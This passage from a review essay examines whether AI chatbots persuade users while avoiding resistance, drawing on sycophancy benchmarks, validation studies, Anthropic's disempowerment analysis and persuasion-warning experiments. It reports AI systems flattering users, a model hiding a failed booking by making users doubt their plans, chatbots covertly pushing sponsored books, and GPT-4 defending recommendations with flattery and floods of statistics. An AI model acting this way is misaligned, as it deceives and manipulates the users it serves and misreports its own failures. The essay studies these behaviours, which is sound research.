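Training Qwen3-8B, one of the three models, reduced the share of its replies with directive phrases such as "you should" from 31.0% to 22.1%. The judge rated the trained version better at respecting the client's autonomy in 61% of comparisons, but better at keeping the goal in view in only 40%. (A score of 50% would mean no change.) When the researchers let training move the model further from its starting point, the autonomy figure rose to 73% and the goal figure fell to 26%. All three models got worse at keeping the goal in view, while only two got better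 at respecting autonomy.

In one exchange, a client said they drank five or six beers over an evening, not all in a row. The original model replied that this could still be binge drinking and asked how the client felt about it, while the trained model replied that the client had made a good point.

Penalising pushiness therefore seems to have made the models give way more often, and there is no sign that they learned to push in secret. The experiment could have missed secret pushing, though, because the judge chose the reply that did more to keep the client's goal in view, and subtle steering that never mentioned the goal might have looked like giving up. The measure of persistence is also not very reliable, since three people with counselling training often disagreed about it. The loss of persistence was not inevitable. When the researchers instructed the untrained Qwen3-8B to roll with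 resistance, it scored 81% on autonomy, and its persistence did not fall significantly.

*Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) measures reactance in people, but it compares two designs of AI agent instead of one model before and after training. People reported less reactance when the agent adapted its stance to theirs than when it kept to its own position (2.09 against 2.75). Compliments from the agent made no significant difference. If preference training makes a model agree with people more, it could therefore lower their reactance without making the model more persuasive.

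## Do sycophancy evaluations detect this?

Sycophancy evaluations can show that a model gives in to its users, but not whether it persuades them. They do detect one kind of low-reactance influence, because agreeing with people can change what they do. However, they would mostly miss a model that gently steered people towards something they hadn't wanted.

### What the tests measure

Suppose the user with the blood-pressure tablets says that people who feel well don't need them. One kind of test checks whether a model agrees with a false claim like this. Another checks whether a model that has answered correctly drops its answer when the user objects. In a third, the user asks whether they were right to stop taking them, and the test checks whether the model approves of the decision.

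Hedrih (2026), in *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them*, describes a test in which researchers repeated a false statement, such as that a square has five sides, throughout a conversation. Seven models affirmed the statement in 0.08% to 12.3% of their responses. Some models switched unpredictably between accepting and rejecting it, so asking only once could give either result.

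Models did worse in a test of how they handle pushback, published in November 2026 in a report by UNESCO and University College London on what AI models say about the climate. *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026) says that the researchers objected to correct answers from 15 models, and that all 15 abandoned a significant share of those answers, mostly at the first objection. The report doesn't give results for each model, so Illingworth ran a similar test on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. ChatGPT stopped correcting a false claim when Illingworth posed as a scientist. Illingworth's test covered only 27 conversations, too few to rank the three products.

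Questions about a user's own conduct often have no right answer, so researchers need another standard. *When the market asks no price* summarises ELEPHANT, a 2026 benchmark that compares models with people. On moral questions, models protected the user's self-image up to 46 percentage points more often than people did. In 48% of moral conflicts, they affirmed both sides, so they can't have been judging those conflicts on their merits. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) instead uses readers' impressions. It tested a questionnaire on 877 people, who read conversations between a chatbot and a user and rated how the chatbot behaved.

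These scores aren't interchangeable. A model might never agree that a square has five sides but still tell a user that they were right not to invite their sister to a party.

### How often do models take the user's side?

The best-known study of validation, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026), compared 11 models with human judgements on two sets of prompts. One contained 3,027 general requests for advice. The other contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. For each of these posts, the community had decided that the poster had behaved badly.

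The paper states that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans, and Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reports that a model is "49 percent more likely" to do so. The gap is actually about 49 percentage points. On the general questions, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the paper's chart shows the models 48 points higher, at about 87%. A 48% increase would have put the models at only about 58%. On the Reddit posts, the models sided with the user 51% of the time and people 0%, so a percentage increase can't be calculated. Stanford University (2026) confirms that the headline figure averages these two sets.

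So the usual wording understates the difference on general questions, where the models endorsed users more than twice as often as people did. In a preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported a headline figure of 50%. They reported 1,604 participants instead of 2,405 because they had not yet added one of the experiments.

The comparison's design also makes models look more sycophantic. People scored 0% on the Reddit posts because the researchers chose only posts where the community had sided against the writer. On the general questions, the human answers came from popular Reddit comments and professional advice columnists, who may be blunter than most people's friends. The rates also leave out answers that neither endorsed nor rejected what the user did. The median model took a clear position on only 885 of the 3,027 general questions, so the 87% is based on fewer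 than a third of its answers.

The models' rates on the Reddit posts also varied widely, from 18% for Google's Gemini to 79% for Qwen, a Chinese model, according to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*. A third set contained 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as forging a signature. The models endorsed the act in 47% of the answers that took a position. The newest OpenAI model in the comparison was GPT-5, from August 2025, so these rates may not hold for current models.

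### What agreement does to people

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being the person Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in one of four disputes, then read a reply that either affirmed or criticised that person's actions. In the third, participants discussed a dispute from their own lives with a chatbot that either affirmed or criticised their actions for eight turns. The table shows ratings after affirmation minus ratings after criticism, on seven-point scales.

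| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real dispute, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. After criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after affirmation. The affirming replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may be one reason for the difference.

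People nevertheless rated the affirming replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to return to the chatbot with similar questions. Their trust in its competence rose by 6% to 8%, and their trust in its integrity by 6% to 9%. The researchers didn't measure reactance, but this is the pattern one would expect from low-reactance influence, because people liked the replies that affected what they intended to do.

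People who got the critical reply were more willing to apologise, even though they liked it less. This also counts against the idea that criticism mostly makes people hold their position more firmly. A developer who trained a model on these ratings would make it less likely to give the critical reply, which did more to encourage an apology.

The experiments had no neutral group, so they can't establish how much of the gap came from affirmation and how much from criticism. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as agreement. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes political experiments with a neutral comparison, in which the chatbot talked about owning cats and dogs.

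Neither a warmer tone nor an AI label changed how much the affirming replies affected people's judgement, even though people trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it. Companion-app users and flattered shoppers similarly noticed what was going on but didn't resist it.

*맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026) describes a newer experiment in which Hall and Hart asked 438 people to discuss a relationship problem with a chatbot that validated their views, one that challenged them, or a popular model with its default settings. People liked the validating chatbot more, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more, wrote longer replies and explained their thinking in more depth. The default chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one.

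Hall and Hart took the longer replies as a sign of deeper thought. But some of the extra words may have been self-defence, since people who were angry with a companion chatbot also wrote more. Each person had only one conversation, and the researchers didn't check whether anyone made a better decision. Still, the default and validating chatbots were similar, which suggests that ordinary users already get something close to the validating one.

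### What happens in real conversations?

These experiments lasted minutes. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) instead studied 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, during one week in December 2025 to find out how often an assistant might disempower its users. They define people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

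The user with the tablets could be disempowered in any of these ways. They might come to believe that high blood pressure is harmless. They might start to put convenience above their health, even though they care more about the latter. Or they might send their doctor an angry message the assistant wrote that doesn't reflect how they feel.

A transcript rarely shows someone's real values, so the researchers measured the potential for disempowerment instead of the harm itself. They had Claude Opus 4.5 rate that potential in each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a lenient standard on a four-level scale.

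Anthropic reports in its summary that about 1 in 1,300 conversations had severe potential to distort beliefs, compared with 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild potential appeared in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and 5% of those about health, but under 1% of those about software.

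These rates are per conversation, so the share of people affected at some point could be much higher. Lee cites a South Korean survey of 1,019 recent users of generative AI, 44% of whom had used it for mental health or counselling. Of those, 17.8% said they had followed its advice in a major decision, such as leaving a job or a partner. The survey shows how often the stakes are high, though following advice isn't disempowering in itself.

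#### How users rated these conversations

Sharma and colleagues also analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user, whether in their beliefs, values or actions, got a higher share of thumbs-up than average.

Ratings were below average when the user seemed to have already acted on Claude's judgement of right and wrong, or sent a message it had written. The researchers compared different conversations, and nobody rated the same one twice, so the ratings don't show whether people approve at first and regret it later. The researchers also identified these cases partly by signs of regret, such as "I should have listened to my intuition", and a user who writes that is unlikely to give a thumbs-up.

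Users who seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it are the exception, and a more troubling case, because they still gave above-average ratings. If they didn't know they had been misled, neither reactance nor a thumbs-down could have protected them.

The team also tested whether a reward model would favour disempowering answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit such answers, had Claude write up to 32 replies to each, and kept the reply that the reward model scored highest. Choosing replies this way didn't change the share of disempowering ones much. So the reward model's scores didn't show the preference for such replies seen in users' ratings, but they didn't counteract the behaviour either.

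#### Asking to be told what to do

Anthropic stresses that these users were "not being passively manipulated". They asked Claude what to do, what to write and whether they were in the wrong, and they rarely disputed the answers. Some replies were as forceful as any message in a reactance experiment, with phrases such as "you must leave" and "do this now".

Under Brehm's theory, one explanation is that someone who asks for instructions may no longer see the choice as theirs, so an order doesn't threaten their freedom. If so, an assistant that users already treat as an authority wouldn't need to soften its language to avoid reactance. This can't be confirmed from the transcripts, because the researchers didn't measure how pressured anyone felt.

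### Could flattery make people easier to persuade?

*Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) points out that research on human sycophancy treats it as strategic, as when someone flatters a superior or a person they hope to persuade. An AI model may flatter people simply because its training rewarded agreement, but the flattery could still make them more receptive to its next recommendation, whether or not the model has that goal.

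This could happen if agreement makes users trust the assistant more, feel less need to guard their independence, or get into the habit of asking it to decide. The assistant might first tell the user with the tablets that they know their own body best, and a week later the user might accept its suggestion of a herbal remedy.

There is some evidence for the first two. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, affirmation increased trust, and participants often called the affirming chatbot "objective" or "fair". In the experiment that measured perceived objectivity, affirmation had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* found that people felt less reactance when a chatbot adapted its opinions to theirs.

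That study also tested how agreement and friendliness combine. In it, 224 people discussed self-driving cars with a GPT-4o chatbot. It either adopted their view or kept presenting both sides, and was either full of praise or neutral in manner. The table shows how authentic people found it, on average, out of 7.

| Chatbot's manner | Adopted the user's view | Kept to both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Full of praise | 3.55 | 4.03 |
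| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Agreeing with users made the chatbot seem more authentic when its tone was neutral but less authentic when it was full of praise, perhaps because praise and agreement together made people suspicious. People who found the chatbot more authentic tended to trust it more. Praise without agreement also raised trust, by making the chatbot feel more like a person. Subtle agreement could therefore win more trust than the gushing style GPT-4o was criticized for in April 2025, and it would be harder to spot.

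However, the differences are small, and participants saw little contrast between the two chatbots. They rated the praising chatbot 4.97 for how complimentary it was and the neutral one 4.81. This similarity could also explain why compliments had no significant effect on reactance.

People's opinions of self-driving cars didn't change significantly overall. This is weaker evidence against influence than it seems, because a chatbot that agrees with everyone would make supporters keener and sceptics more doubtful, and the two shifts could cancel out. But most participants changed their views only slightly or not at all.

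The evidence on habit is correlational. *How AI sycophancy shapes learner autonomy in digitalized learning* found that students who saw their AI tutor as more sycophantic regulated their own learning less, depended on AI more and felt less autonomous. Students who thought their tutor challenged them showed the opposite pattern. Sycophancy may not be the cause, since students who already rely on AI might use it in ways that invite agreement.

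These studies support the idea that agreement earns trust and lowers resistance. They don't yet show that a model can use that trust to change someone's mind, because none of them had a chatbot flatter people and then recommend something they hadn't wanted.

### Why a low score doesn't rule out steering

An assistant that secretly steered the user towards continuing with the tablets would pass all three kinds of test if it didn't accept the claim that people who feel well can do without them, didn't drop its view when the user objected, and never endorsed the plan to stop. It might also score higher than an honest assistant that changed its advice when the user mentioned getting dizzy, if a poorly designed test counted any change of mind as giving in.

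A model can persuade people without agreeing with them. The political chatbots tested by Hackenburg and colleagues changed people's opinions while arguing for a fixed position throughout. In the booking experiment by Williams and colleagues, the model hid a failed booking by making users doubt whether they wanted the trip. This went against the users' wishes, so a test for excessive agreement would not detect it. Williams and colleagues also found that existing benchmarks missed manipulation their models had learned.

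Anthropic's data suggest that sycophancy can fall while the potential for disempowerment rises. The company reports that sycophancy has declined across generations of its models. Yet among conversations that users rated, the share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't explain the rise, which may reflect changes in who gives feedback or what they discuss. Anthropic concludes that reducing sycophancy is "necessary but not sufficient".

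Even the disempowerment ratings are better at finding open dependence than hidden influence. On the scale for value judgements, a conversation counts as severe if the user systematically hands moral decisions to the AI, but only mild if the AI "may subtly influence" a user who remains in charge. In the reward-model test, the automated grader sometimes judged identical advice differently because one version added a phrase such as "but you know best". A model could therefore score better by reminding users of their freedom, without changing what it was steering them to do.

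Developers can also reduce sycophancy without affecting other kinds of influence. Lee describes a Georgia Tech study that ran 1,280 simulated conversations between eight models and users with delusions. Telling the models not to reinforce beliefs just to please the user cut the share of replies that affirmed a delusion by 73.8%. But that instruction only rules out agreeing to please, so it wouldn't stop a model from steering users toward beliefs they don't already hold.

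*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) reports that people argue less with an AI than with a person, and that this makes them easier to persuade. Sycophancy tests can't detect this effect if they score only the model's replies, because those scores don't show how users respond.

Penalising sycophancy could make steering more likely. In the worked example of the four answers about the tablets, users approved most of agreement. If developers penalise agreement heavily enough to remove it, concealed steering has the highest approval, at .70, ahead of candid reasons at .60. These numbers are illustrative, and the order would reverse if users rated candid reasons above concealed steering. But the booking model made a similar switch when a filter removed its lies from the training data.

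## Do people resist a chatbot that tries to persuade them?

People resist persuasive chatbots mostly when something alerts them to the persuasion. Without a warning, a short political conversation with a chatbot can move opinions by more than ten points on a 100-point scale, and most people don't get angry. Labeling the chatbot as an AI doesn't change this. Warning people that the chatbot may be trying to persuade them roughly halved the effect in political experiments in the UK and the US, but a similar warning reduced it much less when people were choosing a book.

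### Are chatbots more persuasive than people?

Until recently, people did not seem to resist a chatbot that tried to persuade them. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants that compared language models with human persuaders. The average difference in persuasiveness was 0.02 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. But the results varied widely, and most of them concern older technology. The search for studies ended in May 2025, the oldest model was GPT-3, and seven of the 12 comparisons used a single written message instead of a conversation.

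Hölbling and colleagues also looked at whether the model, format and topic together could explain the variation. In that analysis, conversations did better than single messages, but GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 also did better than GPT-4, which is hard to believe. The researchers acknowledge that with only 12 results, such an analysis can easily fit noise.

Newer models are clearly more persuasive than people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had participants rate a UK policy proposal, discuss it by text with a chatbot or a person, and rate it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the policies, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinions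 on a 100-point scale, compared with a non-political chat.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion | Chatbot's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Forty-three of the debaters came back for coaching, in which they practised against the chatbot that had beaten them and could see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. In a separate experiment, the AI raised more than three times as much money for Save the Children as professional canvassers did.

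The chatbot's advantage came from writing longer replies faster. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. This fits the earlier UK experiments, in which political chatbots seemed to change people's minds by giving them more factual claims.

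The chatbot's lead over human persuaders was larger among people who began with little support for the policy (8.7 points) than among those who began with a lot (3.7 points), though some of the difference between the two groups may be because supporters had less room to move. Of the people who started out opposed, 48% ended up in favour after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person. Opponents have a view to defend, so if people strongly resented persuasion by a machine, it should have shown up among them. These results don't rule out reactance, since the chatbot might have done even better without it.

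People may also expect less persuasion from a machine. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes research by Tormala and Lu, who found that people are more receptive to opposing messages if they think an AI wrote them. People consider AI better informed and less biased than a person, and less intent on persuading them.

### Do people object to AI persuasion in advance?

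People are less welcoming of chatbot persuasion when someone describes it to them beforehand. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in each of the US and the UK to name a political or social issue that mattered to them. Participants then imagined that either a human campaigner or an AI chatbot from the opposing side had contacted them, either to offer information or to change their opinion with persuasion techniques.

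The table shows how much each feature changed the average rating on a seven-point scale.

| Rating | Persuasive instead of informational (US / UK) | AI instead of human (US / UK) |
|---|---|---|
| Threat to freedom | +0.87 / +0.79 | +0.19 / +0.27 |
| Acceptability | −0.50 / −0.57 | −0.58 / −0.55 |
| Willingness to take part | −0.18 / −0.23 | +0.02 / −0.03 |

All the effects on threat and acceptability are statistically significant. On willingness to take part, only the UK effect of persuasion is.

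Persuasion and AI seem to bother people for different reasons. Open persuasion mainly made people feel that their freedom was under threat, as reactance theory predicts. The use of AI added only slightly to that feeling, but it made the outreach about as unacceptable as persuasion did. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that people think a machine is the wrong sort of participant in politics. Contrary to their expectations, combining AI with persuasion didn't bother people more than the two separate effects added together. In the UK, the use of AI mattered less on four of the six measures when the outreach was already meant to persuade.

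The descriptions probably exaggerate the effect of persuasion on perceived threat. The informational campaigner ended by "leaving it to you what to do with this information", which resembles the restoration postscripts researchers use to reduce reactance. The persuasive campaigner adapted its arguments to people's concerns "to better change your opinion", which few real campaigns would admit. All participants were also thinking about an issue they cared about, which would strengthen any reactance.

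Disapproval hardly affected people's willingness to take part. Willingness was already low, at 3.58 in the US and 3.80 in the UK, so it had limited room to fall. But people can also go along with a practice they find objectionable, as the companion-app experiments suggested.

### Does it help to know what the chatbot is trying to do?

The same two researchers, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, then tested real conversations in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026). They had 1,500 UK adults chat for two to six turns with a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The chatbot argued for one of 60 policies, chosen because people's views on them had shifted a lot in an earlier study. They instructed it to persuade with facts and evidence, and not to mention that it was trying to persuade.

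One group saw no label. Another saw a card before the chat, and a banner throughout it, saying that their conversation partner was an AI. A third group got the same label plus a disclosure of the chatbot's intent. Their card stated the position the chatbot would argue for, quoted its instructions and revealed that it had been told to hide its aim. The chatbot had no information about which group a person was in, so it couldn't adjust to it.

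| What people saw | Shift in opinion (out of 100) | Persuasion knowledge (1–7) | Counterarguing (1–7) | Anger (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 | 4.63 | 3.45 | 1.72 |
| AI label | 13.1 | 4.49 | 3.60 | 1.74 |
| AI label and intent disclosure | 6.3 | 5.20 | 4.09 | 1.87 |

(The last three columns are estimates for a person who began neutral about the policy.)

The AI label had practically no effect, while the intent disclosure cut persuasion by about half. The disclosure's estimated effect was negative for all 60 policies. About a fifth of the people who saw it didn't remember it afterwards, and the researchers estimate that it reduced persuasion by 8.6 points among those who took it in.

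People who saw the disclosure also argued more with the chatbot. In 15.5% of cases they used a phrase such as "I disagree" or "not convinced" at least once, compared with about 7% in each of the other groups. They didn't leave sooner, and on average they wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no label. But in ordinary life, some of them might never have started the conversation.

The disclosure contained several pieces of information, so we can't tell from the experiment which one mattered. Learning that a chatbot was instructed to hide its purpose might put people off more than learning the purpose itself. People who saw the disclosure also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and were more in favour of penalising the campaign. A campaign would therefore have little reason to volunteer this information.

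Even without a label, people were somewhat aware that the chatbot was trying to persuade them. Their average persuasion knowledge score was 4.63, above the midpoint of 4, perhaps because the researchers presented the chat as outreach from a campaign. Answering the persuasion knowledge questions after the conversation could also have made them suspicious. This vague awareness did not prevent a shift of 12.6 points, so to resist, people may need a clear warning at the start or details of what the chatbot will do.

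#### The EU's rule on chatbots

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026, two days after the experiment finished. It requires chatbot providers to make sure people know they are interacting with an AI, but not to say what the chatbot is trying to achieve.

The experiment suggests that this rule won't protect people much from persuasion by a chatbot when they already know it is one. Nearly everyone who saw the label remembered it, but they learned nothing new from it. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked participants who they had been talking to, 98% of the group with no label said an AI chatbot. Almost 30% of that group remembered a label they had never seen.

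The rule could still be useful. A label could matter more on social media, where people may not realise that an AI wrote a post. Knowing that they are talking to a machine may also benefit people in ways unrelated to persuasion. The participants were British, so the experiment tested the idea behind the rule, not its effect in the EU.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr see a better model in the EU's separate regulation on political advertising, although it doesn't cover chatbots. It requires political advertisements to name their sponsor, and it requires advertisers who target people using personal data to explain the main logic of the targeting.

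### Does a general warning work?

People don't seem to need the details of a chatbot's instructions to resist its persuasion. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) briefly warned some participants before a political conversation that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue.

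In the first experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5, and some were also told which side the chatbot would take. Across both experiments, the warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48% (95% confidence interval: 37% to 60%). The warning that included the chatbot's side worked no better than the general one, but the second experiment had only about 400 people per group and could have missed a small difference.

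The reduction looks smaller in points, averaging about 2 on a 100-point scale, compared with almost 7 in the UK experiment. The average change without a warning was 8.4 points, so a reduction of 2 would be closer to a quarter than a half. The averages appear to differ because they weight the topics and experiments differently, and the 8.4 figure is very uncertain (interval 0.5 to 16.3).

The percentage could also be too low. The chatbots argued against each person's initial view unless it was close to neutral, and people who give an extreme answer tend to give a milder one the second time anyway. Some of the change was therefore probably not persuasion, and no warning could have prevented it.

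The general warning and the AI label both mention AI, but only the warning gives people a reason to think the system might have an aim of its own or someone else's. If people usually think of AI as unbiased, as Tormala and Lu found, the word "AI" alone could even reassure them.

### Why did a warning barely help shoppers?

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested a warning in an online bookshop. They asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose an e-book to receive after the study, and secretly made a random fifth of the catalogue "sponsored". Some people used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books near the top. Others talked to one of five leading AI models, which had instructions in some versions to push the sponsored books.

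| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | – |
| Chatbot that pushed them | 61.2% | 22.3% |
| Chatbot that pushed them, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | – |
| Chatbot with instructions to hide that it was pushing them | 40.7% | 14.6% |

The warning and labels lowered the share who chose a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Given the published margins of error, the true reduction could be up to about 12 points. Even that would be less than a third of the chatbot's advantage over the search page, whereas the political warnings removed around half of the effect.

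The difference may be that people with an opinion on housing policy want to protect it, while people who have come for a free book have no favourite to defend. The sponsored books were also chosen at random, so there was no reason to think they were worse than the others. Shoppers are used to sponsored products and may not see a label as a reason to refuse one. A fairer test of protection would use products that are bad for the buyer.

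Participants could swap their book for a dollar, both before and after the researchers told them which books were sponsored. After they were told, the share who kept the book fell by about 5 percentage points in all three groups whose chatbot had pushed sponsored books, compared with 1.2 points after the ordinary search. Most people who had kept their book still wanted it. Salvi and colleagues interpret the drop as reactance. It could equally be a sensible reassessment, because a recommendation is weaker evidence that a book is good if the seller had a motive for making it.

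The results for the secretive chatbot count against the assumption, made in the worked example of the blood-pressure tablets, that concealed steering persuades best. In the bookshop, hiding the persuasion made it less effective, probably because the model had to push less hard to avoid notice. Open persuasion with a warning sold more books than hidden persuasion without one. Training that rewarded only sales would then favour the open approach, unless customers who noticed the bias complained or left.

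### What happens when users argue back?

People who suspect a chatbot is trying to persuade them may challenge it, but this gives it another chance to persuade them. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study of 72 Boston Consulting Group consultants who used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictional company's clothing brands deserved investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the tactics GPT-4 used when the consultants tried to check its answers.

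When a consultant questioned its recommendation, GPT-4 first produced more statistics to support it. If the consultant persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be transparent, but kept its conclusion. After further challenges, it used a wider mix of claims about its credibility, logical arguments and attempts to build rapport. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that GPT-4 sent large amounts of unrequested analysis, which could overwhelm people into overriding their own judgement.

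An apology can make the model seem to have conceded, even when its recommendation is the same. Such replies might reduce reactance without giving the user any more say. The extra statistics could have a similar effect, because they seem to help the user check the answer.

The evidence is limited, though, because Walsh describes how the model replied but not how often the consultants changed their minds. The researchers also didn't randomly assign people to challenge the model, so the consultants who challenged it most may have seen the weakest recommendations. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, reports 244 consultants, so the 72 may be only those who questioned the model's answers.

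Stephen Downes, who writes about education technology, objects that the model dates from 2023 and that the task may not have had a correct answer. If it didn't, a business student might defend a recommendation too. He also argues that a model asked to validate its answer is imitating how people respond to that request.

The findings seem to conflict with tests of sycophancy, in which models often abandoned correct answers as soon as a user objected. The type of challenge may explain the difference, because a user who insists that a fact is wrong gives the model another answer to agree with, while one who asks for evidence invites it to defend its first answer. In both cases, the reply doesn't reliably show whether the first answer was right, so the researchers recommend checking facts outside the chat.

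### Is this resistance reactance?

The UK disclosure experiment measured both parts of state reactance, anger and negative thoughts (counterarguing). Compared with the AI label alone, the intent disclosure raised counterarguing by 0.31 standard deviations and anger by 0.11, though the increase in anger was not statistically significant. Persuasion knowledge rose most, by about half a standard deviation.

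Freedom-threatening language typically increases anger by about 0.43 standard deviations and negative thoughts by about 0.35, based on the correlations in Li and Shi's meta-analysis. The disclosure increased counterarguing about as much as such language increases negative thoughts, but it increased anger only about a quarter as much. The comparison is rough because many reactance studies count the thoughts people write down, while Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked people to rate how much they had argued in their heads.

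This looks more like persuasion knowledge than classic reactance. People learned what the chatbot was trying to do, examined its arguments more critically and changed their views less, mostly without getting annoyed. The general warning in the American experiments may have worked the same way, but Orchinik and Rand don't report whether it made anyone angry.

Reactance could still have played a part. Anger was slightly higher after the disclosure than with no label, by 0.15 on the seven-point scale, although the researchers didn't correct that comparison for the number of tests they ran. Given the margins of error, anger could have risen about as much as counterarguing did. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also didn't measure perceived freedom threat in this experiment, though describing a campaign as persuasive had raised it considerably in their earlier one. People may have felt that the chatbot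 was threatening their freedom but responded calmly because it was polite and factual.

The order of the questions is another problem. Participants gave their final opinion before they rated their anger and counterarguing, so some who hadn't changed their minds may have concluded from this that they must have argued back.

### Were people right to be persuaded?

An automated fact-check rated 95.7% of the 12,681 claims in the UK disclosure experiment as accurate. If people moved 12.6 points because they learned something true, their lack of resistance was not a failure, since good evidence ought to change people's minds. In that case, the disclosure may have done some harm by leading people to dismiss accurate information.

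True statements can still mislead if they all favour one side. The chatbot was instructed to support its assigned policy whatever the evidence, so it would have found something favourable to say even about a bad one. Someone who knows this should give each fact less weight than if it came from a neutral adviser. Some discounting is therefore reasonable, but the experiment can't show whether halving the effect was too much or too little.

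Orchinik and Rand found that general trust in AI fell by only 0.8 points out of 100 after the warning, which was not statistically significant, so the warning probably didn't make people distrust AI as a whole. But people who trust AI in general could still have discounted everything this chatbot said, not just its weak arguments. Neither team tested whether a warned person would still believe a balanced chatbot, or would reject false claims more readily than true ones. Orchinik and Rand call for research on how to reduce manipulation without losing the benefits of accurate AI.

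If warnings make people discount a chatbot's arguments indiscriminately, they will cause false alarms, as reactance does. The user with the blood-pressure tablets might read that AI can manipulate people and then dismiss a sound explanation of their stroke risk.

People may also have under-reported how much their opinions changed, because someone who has just read that a chatbot is trying to persuade them might not like to admit that it succeeded. The American housing experiment included a choice about where to donate $100, which is harder to distort than a rating, but the researchers averaged it with answers to four survey questions. The bookshop experiment measured a real choice, and its warning had little effect.

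When the researchers wrote these warnings, they also knew what they had told the chatbots to do, an advantage that may be missing in practice. If a model had learned to steer people during training, its instructions might not mention persuasion, and a card that quoted them would not warn the user. A general warning would still apply, but it might be less convincing when an assistant seems to be just helping. The participants in the UK experiment knew that a campaign was behind the chat, whereas the user with the tablets has asked an assistant for advice and has much less reason to suspect that it is trying to persuade them.

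## Where does skilled communication end and the erosion of autonomy begin?

Influence that avoids reactance erodes people's autonomy when it works only because they misunderstand the facts, their options or what the speaker is doing. Gentleness alone doesn't erode autonomy. Some people will only take good advice if it is given gently, and the best evidence for this comes from psychotherapy.

### Motivational interviewing

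The psychologists William Miller and Stephen Rollnick developed motivational interviewing, the counselling style that Chen and colleagues trained small models to use. If a counsellor argues for a change that a client has mixed feelings about, the client tends to argue against it and may end up convinced by their own arguments. So the counsellor tries to get the client to argue for the change.

The basic techniques are open-ended questions, affirmations, reflective listening and summaries. An assistant could ask the user who wants to stop taking blood-pressure tablets what made them consider it. It could acknowledge the effort they have put into their health, then repeat back that the tablets make them dizzy but they are also afraid of a stroke like their father's. It could then sum up both sides and ask what they want to do.

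Motivational interviewing is not neutral, because the counsellor listens for anything the client says in favour of changing and asks to hear more about it. But the reasons are the client's own, and Miller and Rollnick insist that the method isn't a way of tricking people into doing what they don't want to do.

*Adapting psychotherapy to patient reactance level*, a meta-analysis of 13 controlled studies with 1,208 patients, found that highly reactant patients, who tend to resist direction, did better with a reflective, non-directive therapist than with a directive, authoritative one. The effect was large, at 0.79 standard deviations. If results are normally distributed, a random patient with the better-suited therapist would do better than a random patient with the other kind about 71% of the time.

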